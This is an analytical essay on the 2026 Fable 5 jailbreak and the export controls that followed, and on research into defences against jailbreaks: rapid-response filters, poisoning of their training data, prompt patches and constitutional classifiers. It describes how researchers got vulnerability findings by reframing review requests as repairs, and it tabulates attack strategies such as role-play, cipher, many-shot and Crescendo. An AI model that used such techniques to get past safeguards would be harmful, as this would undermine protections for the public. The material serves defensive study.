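Nolan (2026) points out in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to stop a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that lets it control emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the department, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

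The order hurt people with no connection to the jailbreak. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, and French politicians took the shutdown as proof that Europe needed AI that nobody abroad could switch off. The order also took Mythos 5 away from cyber defenders. Anthropic had deliberately relaxed the cyber safeguards in that version for them, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards matters little there.

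On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### What the Amazon researchers did

Anthropic showed the Amazon report privately to Katie Moussouris and asked for her opinion. She described the report in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published on the website of her company, Luta Security. The researchers took open-source code with publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities themselves. They asked Fable 5, Mythos 5 and an Opus model to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked for fixes instead of a review, and took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that test the fixes.

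A chatbot has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so a request to repair code yields much of what a security review would. Asking for repairs works somewhat like the story in a role-play attack, because it removes the sign of harm while leaving the task much the same. But most people who ask a chatbot to repair code actually want it repaired.

Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. She argues that defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and that removing this ability from a model would make it worse at fixing bugs. Kahn (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reports a milder version of her view, that the jailbreak was easy but Fable 5's value to defenders outweighs the risk. The milder version is easier to defend because the researchers did get around a safeguard, whether or not it was a sensible one. Fable 5 had refused to look for vulnerabilities and then gave them much the same information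 in another form.

Moussouris and Anthropic also describe the code differently. Moussouris writes of scripts that test patches, while Anthropic writes that in one case the model produced code showing how someone could exploit the vulnerability. They may well mean the same thing, because a test often has to try to trigger a flaw to prove that it is gone. The same script could help an attacker begin to exploit unpatched software.

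Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on producing the exploit demonstration could do so, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had said in its 12 June statement that public models could find the flaws without any bypass, which makes the comparison fair because the other models didn't need to be jailbroken.

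Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to its Mythos-class models, and the comparison supports this for the code in the report. But the government had most reason to ask whether a request for repairs could also have led Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, and the comparison doesn't show that either way.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's other argument was that the technique had only reached into its safety margin of probably harmless requests. A simplified model shows what the margin is for. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score $s$ between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score is at least $t$. A jailbreak disguises the request and lowers its score by $d$. The request gets through if

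$$s - d < t, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad s < t + d$$

Suppose clearly harmful requests score 0.8 or more, ambiguous ones from 0.5 to 0.8, and harmless ones less than 0.5. A developer without a safety margin sets $t$ at 0.5. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 0.2 then lets through every request that would otherwise score below 0.7, including most of the ambiguous ones. If the developer sets $t$ at 0.3, the same jailbreak lets through only requests that would otherwise score below 0.5, all of them harmless. However, the classifier now also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.5 from people who aren't trying to jailbreak anything.

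The margin gives little protection against a strong disguise. A jailbreak that lowers scores by 0.6 gets requests that would otherwise score up to 0.9 past the stricter threshold. Real jailbreaks disguise some requests better than others, so no single value of $d$ describes them. A narrow jailbreak has a large $d$ for a few requests, and a universal one has a large $d$ for nearly all of them.

The Amazon technique only partly fits this picture. Anthropic describes what it unblocked as routine defensive work that the safeguards block out of caution. But the same announcement uses finding vulnerabilities as its example of an ambiguous request, which the classifiers should block even without a safety margin. The exploit demonstration is even harder to describe as routine defensive work, because Anthropic counts exploit development as a high-risk use. Anthropic's description is supported, however,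 by the fact that much weaker models could exploit the same flaw.

A wide margin also gives testers more to report. They can look for a way past the block on any harmless request, and a successful demonstration may alarm an official who doesn't know that the developer blocked the request only as a precaution. In June the two sides had no agreed way to tell such a case from a serious one, and Anthropic published its draft severity scale only after the suspension.

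### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he claimed that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks argued that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so a bypass that let people operate it must be serious.

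A source close to Anthropic disputed this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The source said that the first call included no details beyond the demand to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

The two versions may conflict less than they seem to. Fable 5 was still online when the order arrived, and according to Politico's reporting, which Nolan summarises, Amodei argued on the phone that the bypass was narrow. An official could honestly have taken that as a refusal, even if Anthropic honestly believed it had not refused to repair a flaw that nobody had described to it. However, ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* mentions reports that Amazon had shared its findings with Anthropic first. If it had, Anthropic could have begun a repair,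 or at least a stopgap, without details from the government.

Accounts of the government's role before the release also differ. A person close to Anthropic claimed in the Miami Herald that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. A source close to the company told Axios only that officials knew of the planned release and did not object.

The jailbreak may not have been the government's only motive. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, although it was unclear which group or how. Anthropic says officials never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. If it was a real concern, a better filter on Fable 5 might not have addressed it. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, suspected that the motive was hostility towards Anthropic,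 which had clashed with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection.

Nearly all of these claims come from people with something at stake. Sacks and the unnamed officials were defending an unprecedented order. Anthropic was defending its main product shortly after filing confidentially to go public, and it ran the comparison with weaker models itself. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, but it also develops its own models, so it has an interest both in Anthropic's success and in competing with it.

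Moussouris is more independent, but not entirely so. Anthropic chose her as a reader, her company sells vulnerability management services, and she has campaigned for years against broad export controls on security tools. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which imposed these controls. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift them, but by her account the signers had not read the Amazon report. Their letter is therefore weak evidence about the technique, though it is good evidence of how much defenders wanted the model back.

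The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, could have resolved more of the uncertainty. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the department that had ordered the suspension, so praise from its staff for the old safeguards would be some evidence of their strength. But this account of the finding comes from Anthropic, and Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials had told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations. Safeguards that are strong overall can also have a specific gap, so even a full report from CAISI might not have shown how serious this one was.

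### The new classifier and its price

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

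The company that built the filter measured the 99% figure, and only for one technique. The figure doesn't measure how often the filter would stop someone who gave another innocent purpose for the same task or put the task inside a story. The filter's benefit is also limited because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own comparison. For the code in the report, a blocked attacker may therefore get an equally good answer. The filter matters for harder code, where Fable 5 would do better than Opus 4.8.

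Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Some increase was probably unavoidable, because the technique looked like ordinary maintenance and a filter that catches it will also flag some real maintenance.

Moussouris had predicted this problem for defenders. After the relaunch, she objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the filter pushes people to a weaker model for daily defensive work, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. Her evidence for the extra false positives is Anthropic's own admission. Her most colourful example, a question about bee flatulence that supposedly triggered a biological weapons filter, concerns a different classifier. She had also claimed in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the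 behaviour, but the block rate counts against that for the described technique.

The government may not have considered the classifier sufficient by itself when it ended the controls. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out other terms in a letter. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity, and Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back.

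### How Anthropic loosened the safeguards

Anthropic's general approach with Fable 5 was to block broadly at first and narrow the safeguards later, as it did for biology in August. Anthropic says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. As a result of that choice, biologists got poorer answers for two months, and those who do professional research still get them.

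The change for programmers came on 1 September with a new model, Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the cyber safeguards will intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, than they did on Fable 5. Programmers can also use the new model to look for vulnerabilities. Requests to write exploits, run penetration tests (authorised attacks on a system) or scan compiled programs for flaws still go to an Opus model.

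This is the best later figure on how much the safeguards disrupt legitimate use, but it mixes two changes. Some interventions disappeared because the classifier got better at recognising harmless requests, and others because Anthropic now permits what it used to block. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times and the new ones intervene 40 times over the same number of sessions. If 45 of the 60 missing interventions were triggered by searches for vulnerabilities that are now permitted, better recognition accounts for only 15. Anthropic also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, which is equivalent only if every intervention that disappeared had been a mistake. Neither figure measures how many false positives the June classifier had added.

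Two months after the relaunch, Anthropic was therefore allowing a more capable model to do the main thing the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. This fits its claim that the behaviour had never been very dangerous, but a company would also do this if customers were complaining and competitors were less strict. Anthropic reports that its own staff, two outside organisations and an automated test by the security company Gray Swan found no critical jailbreak of the new safeguards. That is reassuring about the worst cases, but there could still be many less serious jailbreaks.

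### A patch under pressure

The June classifier blocked the reported technique, as the administration had publicly asked, and the model was back within three weeks of the report. The classifier probably didn't make an attacker's work much harder, because the reported results were ordinary and the same task can be described in many other ways.

Pressure of this kind favours a fix whose success is easy to show. A block rate for a named technique is a single number that officials can test. Many programmers each lost a little time to the fix, but nobody published a figure for that loss. A developer that needs permission to switch its product back on has a strong reason to block too much, and Anthropic's later changes suggest that it blocked too much.

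A less damaging stopgap was probably available on the Friday afternoon. Anthropic could already pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8. It could have lowered the threshold for flagging requests to repair code or, if it really knew nothing about the technique, sent all coding requests to the weaker model for a few days. Programmers would have had worse answers over a weekend, but everyone else would have kept Fable 5. The public accounts don't show whether anyone proposed this or the administration would have accepted it. After 5:21 p.m., rerouting requests was no longer enough because the order depended on who the users were, not what they asked.

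## Training a filter from a few examples of an attack

Anthropic trained its June classifier to recognise the behaviour described in one report, and a filter that narrow may soon need replacing. Ideally, a developer could use a single example to block a whole family of attacks within a day or so, without blocking much else.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) suggests that developers watch for attacks that succeed and quickly block the class each one belongs to, instead of trying to build defences that resist every attack. Such defences had kept failing, and attackers had publicly broken even some of the best within hours of release. A decade of similar work on image recognition had also made little progress.

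### From one jailbreak to a retrained filter

The method begins after an attack has worked. Peng and colleagues assume that thoroughly reviewing every answer before the user sees it would be too slow or expensive, but that the developer can find harmful answers afterwards.

In a step called proliferation, the developer gives a language model the jailbreak and a different harmful request, and asks for a variant that keeps the original attack's strategy and structure. The model first summarises the strategy, then writes a new jailbreak for the new request. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 variants for each attack strategy and spread them evenly over many harmful requests. Because the variants apply the same strategy to many different requests, a filter trained on them should learn to recognise the strategy.

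Unlike automated red-teaming, which looks for new kinds of attack, proliferation stays close to an attack that somebody has already used. The generating model has to write jailbreaks without refusing, so the researchers used an open-weight Llama model and wrote the beginning of its reply themselves.

The developer then adds harmless requests, since a filter trained only on attacks could get a perfect score by blocking everything. Peng and colleagues retrained Llama Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless messages from the WildChat log. The classifier checks only the user's message, before the chatbot answers, so the chatbot can display its answer while still writing it. But such a filter misses a dangerous answer to a message that looks innocent.

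### Choosing the threshold

Before deploying the retrained classifier, the developer has to decide how suspicious a message must look before the classifier blocks it. Let $s(x)$ be the score that the classifier gives message $x$, and let it block every message that scores at least $t$. If the developer is willing to block at most a share $\alpha$ of harmless messages, the best threshold is

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; \Pr[s(x) \ge t \mid x \text{ is an attack}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[s(x) \ge t \mid x \text{ is harmless}] \le \alpha$$

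The developer chooses the threshold $t$ that catches the most attacks while keeping the false positive rate within the limit $\alpha$. In practice, this is the lowest threshold the limit allows. With 10,000 harmless test messages and an $\alpha$ of 0.1%, the classifier may block up to ten messages, so the developer ranks them by score and sets $t$ just above the eleventh highest.

Peng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the refusal rate of the original system, so the new filter could improve only by telling attacks and harmless messages apart more accurately, not by blocking more messages. But they calibrated the threshold on the training data, where classifiers usually do better than on new messages, which may be why refusals of new harmless messages still rose slightly. A developer can avoid this problem by calibrating on messages the classifier hasn't seen.

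The right value of $\alpha$ depends on what the filter guards against. Anthropic in effect accepted a high value by giving Fable 5 a wide safety margin.

### RapidResponseBench

The researchers built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to compare ways of responding. It covers six attack strategies and three chatbots (GPT-4o and small models from Meta and Mistral), each protected by the Llama Guard 2 filter. The researchers ran every strategy on three separate groups of 100 harmful requests. One group supplied the training examples, one tested the filter on familiar attacks, and one tested it on altered attacks of a kind not included in the training examples.

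| Strategy | How the familiar version works | What the altered version changes |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Another model keeps rewriting a request until the chatbot answers | Translates or misspells sensitive words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Uses a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the chatbot to add warnings instead of refusing | Also asks for an agreeable opening |
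| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Adds more examples |
| Crescendo | Moves towards a forbidden subject over several messages | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in code | Uses a different code |

Several of these attacks are close to role-play, though none is purely a role-play attack. ReNeLLM puts requests into invented scenarios, and Crescendo escalates gradually, as long stories can. One variant generated from a PAIR attack was written as a thriller screenplay.

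A separate language model judged whether each attack had obtained harmful content. To measure the effect on ordinary users, the researchers counted refusals of WildChat messages, after removing inappropriate ones. They compared five defences, all of which used the generated variants:

- Guard fine-tuning retrains the classifier as described above.
- Regex uses a language model to write text patterns that match the attacks but not a set of harmless messages. The filter blocks any message that fits a pattern.
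- Embedding turns each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then trains a simple statistical classifier on those numbers.
- Guard few-shot leaves the classifier as it is but shows it the five most similar known attacks along with each new message.
- Defense prompt adds a reminder of the chatbot's principles to the user's message. A language model words the reminder in advance so that it stops a similar known attack.

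### How far one example goes

Guard fine-tuning worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% on average and that of altered attacks by 93.6%.

These reductions don't show how often attacks still worked. Peng and colleagues also report that, with familiar and altered attacks taken together, about 1.3% still succeeded. If both kinds were equally successful at first, we can estimate their original success rate $r$:

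$$\frac{0.004r + 0.064r}{2} = 0.013, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx 0.38$$

The success rate would then have fallen from about 38% to 0.15% for familiar attacks and 2.4% for altered ones. By this rough estimate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 14% of the time with a familiar attack and 91% of the time with an altered one.

The gap between familiar and altered attacks is unsurprising, since the generating model had instructions to stay close to the original. For the cipher strategy, the filter was trained on messages in two simple codes and then tested on Morse code. The gap was wider for defences that depended more on the form of a message. Regex also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold after one example, but it did much worse on altered ones because a text pattern matches only particular wording. The retrained classifier's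 performance fell less, presumably because its underlying language model already represented some of the messages' meaning.

All five defences made the chatbots refuse somewhat more harmless messages, though the increase from guard fine-tuning was small. Its result may be too favourable. Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat, so retraining also taught it what ordinary messages in that collection look like. The researchers had also removed inappropriate messages, which probably left few requests for violent or criminal fiction. The refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how the filter would treat a crime novelist's requests.

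### Many variants matter more than a better generator

Proliferation made guard fine-tuning much more effective. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier without variants, 12% of familiar and altered attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 variants per strategy. In the runs with fewer variants, they repeated the data to keep the training set the same size, so the gain came from more varied examples.

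Proliferation roughly halved the attacks' success rate against regex and embedding. It hardly improved the defense prompt, which had done better than both regex and the retrained classifier without variants. A developer with one example and no time to generate more might therefore be better off starting with a defense prompt.

The quality of the generating model mattered less. The models tested ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the attack success rate against the retrained classifier was about 40% lower with the strongest than with the weakest. The improvement wasn't steady, and the other defences gained little from a more capable generator. Peng and colleagues suggest that other qualities may also matter, such as how varied a model's output is and how strongly its safety training makes it resist the task.

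Some of the generated variants were also useless. When asked for a jailbreak to obtain bomb-making instructions, the generating model once wrote a request for a household device that could warn a community in an emergency. If a developer labels such a request as an attack, the filter learns to block something harmless. Checking the variants before training would use up some of the time that automation saves, but it would be worth it.

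### Attackers who adapt and attacks nobody notices

The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, without trying to beat the retrained filter. A real attacker can keep changing a blocked prompt until it works again. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how the system works might design attacks to exploit its weaknesses, and leave this for further research.

Automation could make that kind of adaptation easy. Anthropic reports that government testers in the US and Britain built a system that improves attacks step by step and used it to turn a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. Their work shows that a partial success can be a good starting point for an attacker, although it didn't test rapid response.

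The benchmark also assumes that the developer already has an example, so it leaves out the time before anyone notices the attack. If people try a jailbreak $n$ times a day and succeed with probability $p$, the number of successes before the new filter goes live is

$$n \, p \, (d + r)$$

where $d$ is the number of days until the developer notices and $r$ is the number of days the repair takes. Suppose there are 200 attempts a day, 40% of them succeed, the developer notices after 20 days, and the repair takes one day. The attack then succeeds 1,680 times. An instant repair would prevent only 80 of those successes, while noticing after five days would prevent 1,200. The retrained filter can't be relied on to notice the next attack either, since Piet and colleagues' self-updating detector missed most attacks of unfamiliar kinds.

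For these reasons, Peng and colleagues think rapid response suits cases where each failure does limited harm. If someone needs a chatbot's help for months to cause harm, blocking the jailbreak in the first week still protects against most of the danger, but blocking it after the first use is too late if one answer is enough.

### Rapid response at Anthropic

Several of the researchers behind rapid response worked at Anthropic, which made the method part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in May 2025. The safeguards are for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic describes its approach as making jailbreaks harder, detecting those that succeed, and improving the defences over time.

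The method suits Anthropic's assumptions about attackers. The company expects that someone building such a weapon would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, though it admits that a short exchange might sometimes be enough. It predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for at most one day in every five to ten, which could still mean 37 to 73 days a year. The prediction depends on Anthropic finding public jailbreaks promptly, which it tries to do partly by paying contractors to watch forums and black markets.

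Anthropic tested proliferation on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier version of its classifiers. It divided the prompts by date, generated variants from the earlier half, and trained a classifier on them. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This test is more realistic than RapidResponseBench because people wrote the attacks and the classifier was tested on later ones. But the people who wrote the later prompts were trying to get past the old classifier, not the new one, and some may have kept using their methods from the first half. The test is good evidence that the filter generalises to the next attacks people would have tried anyway, but weaker evidence about how long it would keep working once attackers noticed it.

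The new classifier also blocked more harmless questions. On a set of difficult biology questions, false positives rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought the classifier had probably become too likely to block questions about biology in general. Anthropic expected that adding harmless questions about advanced biology to the training data would solve the problem, but did not report trying this.

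### A worked example: a lesson scene in a screenplay

The same remedy should help with role-play. Suppose a developer finds a conversation in which a user asked for a film scene where an experienced chemist teaches an apprentice to make an illegal drug, and the chatbot put usable instructions in the dialogue. The filter has to learn to block this request without also blocking harmless requests that involve screenplays, chemists or lessons.

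The developer can vary one feature of the attack at a time and add genuine fiction requests that share that feature:

| Feature | Attacks to generate | Harmless requests to add |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The same kind of lesson about weapons, malware or fraud | Lesson scenes about baking, sailing or a safe school experiment |
| Form | A stage play, a letter, a diary or a game | Crime stories in each of these forms |
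| Characters | Soldiers, hackers or historians instead of a chemist | Poisoners and drug dealers whose methods stay vague |
| Wording | Misspelled, translated or very formal versions | Fiction requests with similar spelling, languages and style |
| Length | The same request spread over several messages | Long role-play games that never ask for usable instructions |

If the developer generates 1,000 attacks and spreads them over 50 forbidden requests, each request appears in 20 versions. The developer could start with 1,000 harmless requests alongside these, half of them fiction like that in the table and half ordinary messages, and should adjust this proportion if the filter blocks too much fiction in tests. Requests from real writers are better than generated ones because they are likely to be more varied.

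Someone should also check the labels. A generated scene should be labelled an attack only if it contains a request for something that would be dangerous outside the story. A scene where a dealer boasts about his product without explaining how to make it should be labelled harmless, even if it is unpleasant. If every screenplay in the training data is an attack, the filter may learn to block all screenplays. OpenAI's 2023 safeguard against known jailbreak prompts seems to have had this kind of fault.

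An average false positive rate can hide the problem. Suppose fiction makes up 5% of harmless traffic, and the new filter blocks 10% of harmless fiction but only 0.1% of everything else. The overall rate is

$$0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. That may look acceptable, although the filter turns away one honest fiction request in ten. The developer can prevent this by setting a second limit for fiction alone and using the higher of the two thresholds. If the overall limit allows a threshold of 0.6 but the fiction limit requires 0.7, the developer sets it at 0.7. The filter then catches fewer attacks, and the developer needs better examples to recover the loss.

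A filter that reads only requests can't judge cases where the danger depends on how much detail the chatbot provides, so the developer may also need a filter that reads the answers.

### Keeping the training data clean

Attackers have some influence over what a system learns if it trains on their prompts. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that attackers could corrupt the training data by submitting specially prepared jailbreaks, causing the retrained classifier to block harmless requests or miss harmful ones.

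The researchers tested two defences. In the first, a separate language model screened each reported jailbreak before proliferation. It missed 10.3% of the corrupted reports overall and 24% of those with the type of corruption that was hardest to detect. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean reports. A developer could make the screening stricter, because losing a clean report does little harm unless it is the only example of a new attack.

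Cleaning the corrupted reports worked poorly. The screening model deleted the entire text of 35% of the reports it correctly flagged and left traces of the corruption in 56%. Discarding a flagged report or having a person examine it is probably safer.

The second defence was to generate the variants with Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. Huang and colleagues tested this defence on a single attack, in which the attacker wanted the classifier to block questions about professional law. The retrained classifier blocked 98% of such questions when an ordinary model generated the variants, and none when SecAlign did.

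Both tests used fixed, handwritten attacks. Huang and colleagues point out that other researchers have broken SecAlign and various detectors with stronger methods, so they regard their results as a lower limit on what attackers can do. They also think a more specialised generating model would resist corruption better but write worse variants.

They argue that a rapid-response system can't adapt quickly, generalise well and resist corrupted data all at once. Their experiments don't establish anything that general, and the SecAlign result suggests that resistance to simple attacks may not require much sacrifice elsewhere. But a developer has good reason to trust reports from strangers less than reports from testers it knows. It can also compare the old and new classifiers on harmless requests, one subject at a time, before deploying the new one. A sudden rise in refusals on one subject would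 be suspicious even if the average had hardly changed.

### A small patch for the model itself

Retraining a filter leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a quick repair, called safety policy patching, that changes the chatbot's answers without changing its weights. Arif and colleagues presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

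A language model first converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers. The patch is 50 more of these lists, placed in front of the prompt. They act somewhat like a written instruction, but training sets the numbers directly, so they don't have to correspond to any words. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the patch adds about 200,000 parameters, or 0.003%.

The patch should make the vulnerable model answer like a safer one. If $\pi'$ gives the safer model's probabilities for the next token, $\pi$ gives the vulnerable model's, and $[P; x]$ is prompt $x$ with patch $P$ in front of it, the ideal patch is

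$$P^* = \arg\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi'(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid [P; x])\big)\right]$$

The KL divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. Developers often can't see another model's probabilities, so Arif and colleagues approximate this goal using only the model's answers. They first train the patch to imitate the safer model's answers, then train it on pairs of answers to prefer the safe one. When they tested each stage alone against toxic language, the first produced fluent text that was still toxic, while the second reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

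The researchers tested the method on three small models that they had made vulnerable by training them to follow instructions without any safety examples. The models gave unsafe answers to 68–70% of 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection. A written safety instruction reduced this to 28–57%, depending on the model, and the patch reduced it to zero for all three. Three jailbreak methods that had always worked on the unpatched models failed every time on the patched ones, although one of them had only five attempts per request.

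A model that refused every request would get the same perfect score. Arif and colleagues don't report how often the patched models refused harmless requests, so the result doesn't show whether the patch would be usable in a product. They did run a general knowledge test on models with a different patch, one that reduced toxic language. Two Llama models lost less than one percentage point, while Aya lost more than five.

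It is easier to confirm that the toxicity patch is small and quick to train. Training it took about 1.7 hours of computing on a graphics processor, compared with roughly 96 hours for the safer model it imitated. The file is under 5 megabytes, and a business running a downloaded model could install it without replacing the model. That would help businesses that want a safer product, but someone who wants harmful answers can leave the patch out.

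Repairing several problems this way is harder. With a patch trained only against toxic language, one model still gave at least one toxic reply to 43% of the test prompts. When the researchers trained the same patch further against gender bias and then against harmful requests, that share rose to 85%. It was 93% when they combined separately trained layers of the patch, and 99% when they averaged three independent patches. The averaged patch also left the model slightly less safe on harmful requests than it was with no patch.

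## The comprehensive fix

Repairing a chatbot one attack at a time has limits, because patches that work alone can fail when a developer combines them. A quick filter is trained to recognise attacks similar to one already reported. A comprehensive fix can also help against attacks nobody has reported, because it targets the harm the developer wants to prevent. It does this by changing which content counts as harmful, how much of a conversation the safeguards can check, or what the chatbot writes.

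Developers have published only a few figures on how long this takes. The table combines them with what Anthropic has reported about its quicker repairs.

| Part of the repair | What it changes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a classifier on new examples | Which attacks it recognises | Hours to about ten days at Anthropic |
| Rewrite the rules behind a classifier | What counts as harmful | Several weeks for Fable 5's biology classifier |
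| Redesign the classifier | How much it can read, and at what cost | About a year between Anthropic's two main designs |
| Retrain the model | What the chatbot writes | About two months for OpenAI's 2025 changes on self-harm |
| Test with human attackers | Nothing directly, but it finds remaining gaps | Two months for Anthropic's first prototype |

### Training data written from rules

The best-documented example is a type of classifier that Anthropic trains on text generated from a list of written rules, called a constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). For chemical weapons, the constitution permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

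A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Other steps translate and paraphrase these texts or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several changes. The developer can cover a new danger by adding a rule and generating more data, without waiting for an attack.

This approach suits role-play attacks because the rules describe forbidden content, regardless of how a request is framed. If the training data contains the same forbidden request as a plain question, a French question and a scene in a play, the classifier is more likely to learn what the three have in common. Like a quick filter, it also needs harmless scenes in its training data.

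The first design used two classifiers. One read the user's message. The other read the chatbot's reply while the chatbot was still writing it, and estimated after every token whether the complete reply would be harmful. If the score got too high, the system cut the reply off. Because one high score ends a reply, the researchers trained this classifier partly on the highest score so far:

$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

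Here $z_\tau$ is the classifier's raw score at token $\tau$, and $\sigma$ converts it into a probability. If the probabilities for four tokens are 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, then $p_t$ stays at 0.7 from the second token on, so a threshold of 0.6 would stop the reply at the second token. Training on the maximum alone can be unstable, because only one token in each reply affects what the classifier learns. Sharma and colleagues therefore began training with each token's own score and gradually moved to the maximum.

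### Thousands of hours of attacks in 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype in a two-month bounty programme. About 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000".

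None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required full detail, no report got more than five answers.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. A developer therefore has to test the whole deployed system as well as the classifier.

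Willison was disappointed that the contest asked for a single universal jailbreak, since one that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The paper does describe partial successes, including nine reports that got more than six answers at the half-detail standard, though many of the best ones exploited the grading, for example by writing answers so long that they earned points for general information.

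Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because someone building a weapon needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on the most successful participant. If ten steps all need a detailed answer and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten with a probability of

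$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$$

or about 0.6%. In practice the attacker could look up some missing answers elsewhere, so the protection would be weaker than this suggests.

Anthropic then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. This version cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but needed 23.7% more computing power. Refusals on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

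The first announcement therefore combined results from two systems. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the more practical version had only undergone automated tests. The February 2025 public challenge, which four people completed, helped fill this gap. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. The system withstood attacks for five of the seven days. Anthropic judged one of the four successful methods universal and another borderline.

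Role-play was among the most successful strategies. Participants often put it in the system prompt, where Wei and colleagues had also found a persona far more effective. They also used ciphers and harmless code words. Participants had two advantages that real attackers would lack. An automatic grader showed them when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

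### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing showed that both classifiers had a weakness. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless text, such as a computer program, and have the chatbot reassemble them. The attacker could also have the chatbot disguise its answer with metaphors or harmless names for chemicals, which had defeated the classifier that read only answers. Fiction makes such substitutions easy because a story can give any word a new meaning.

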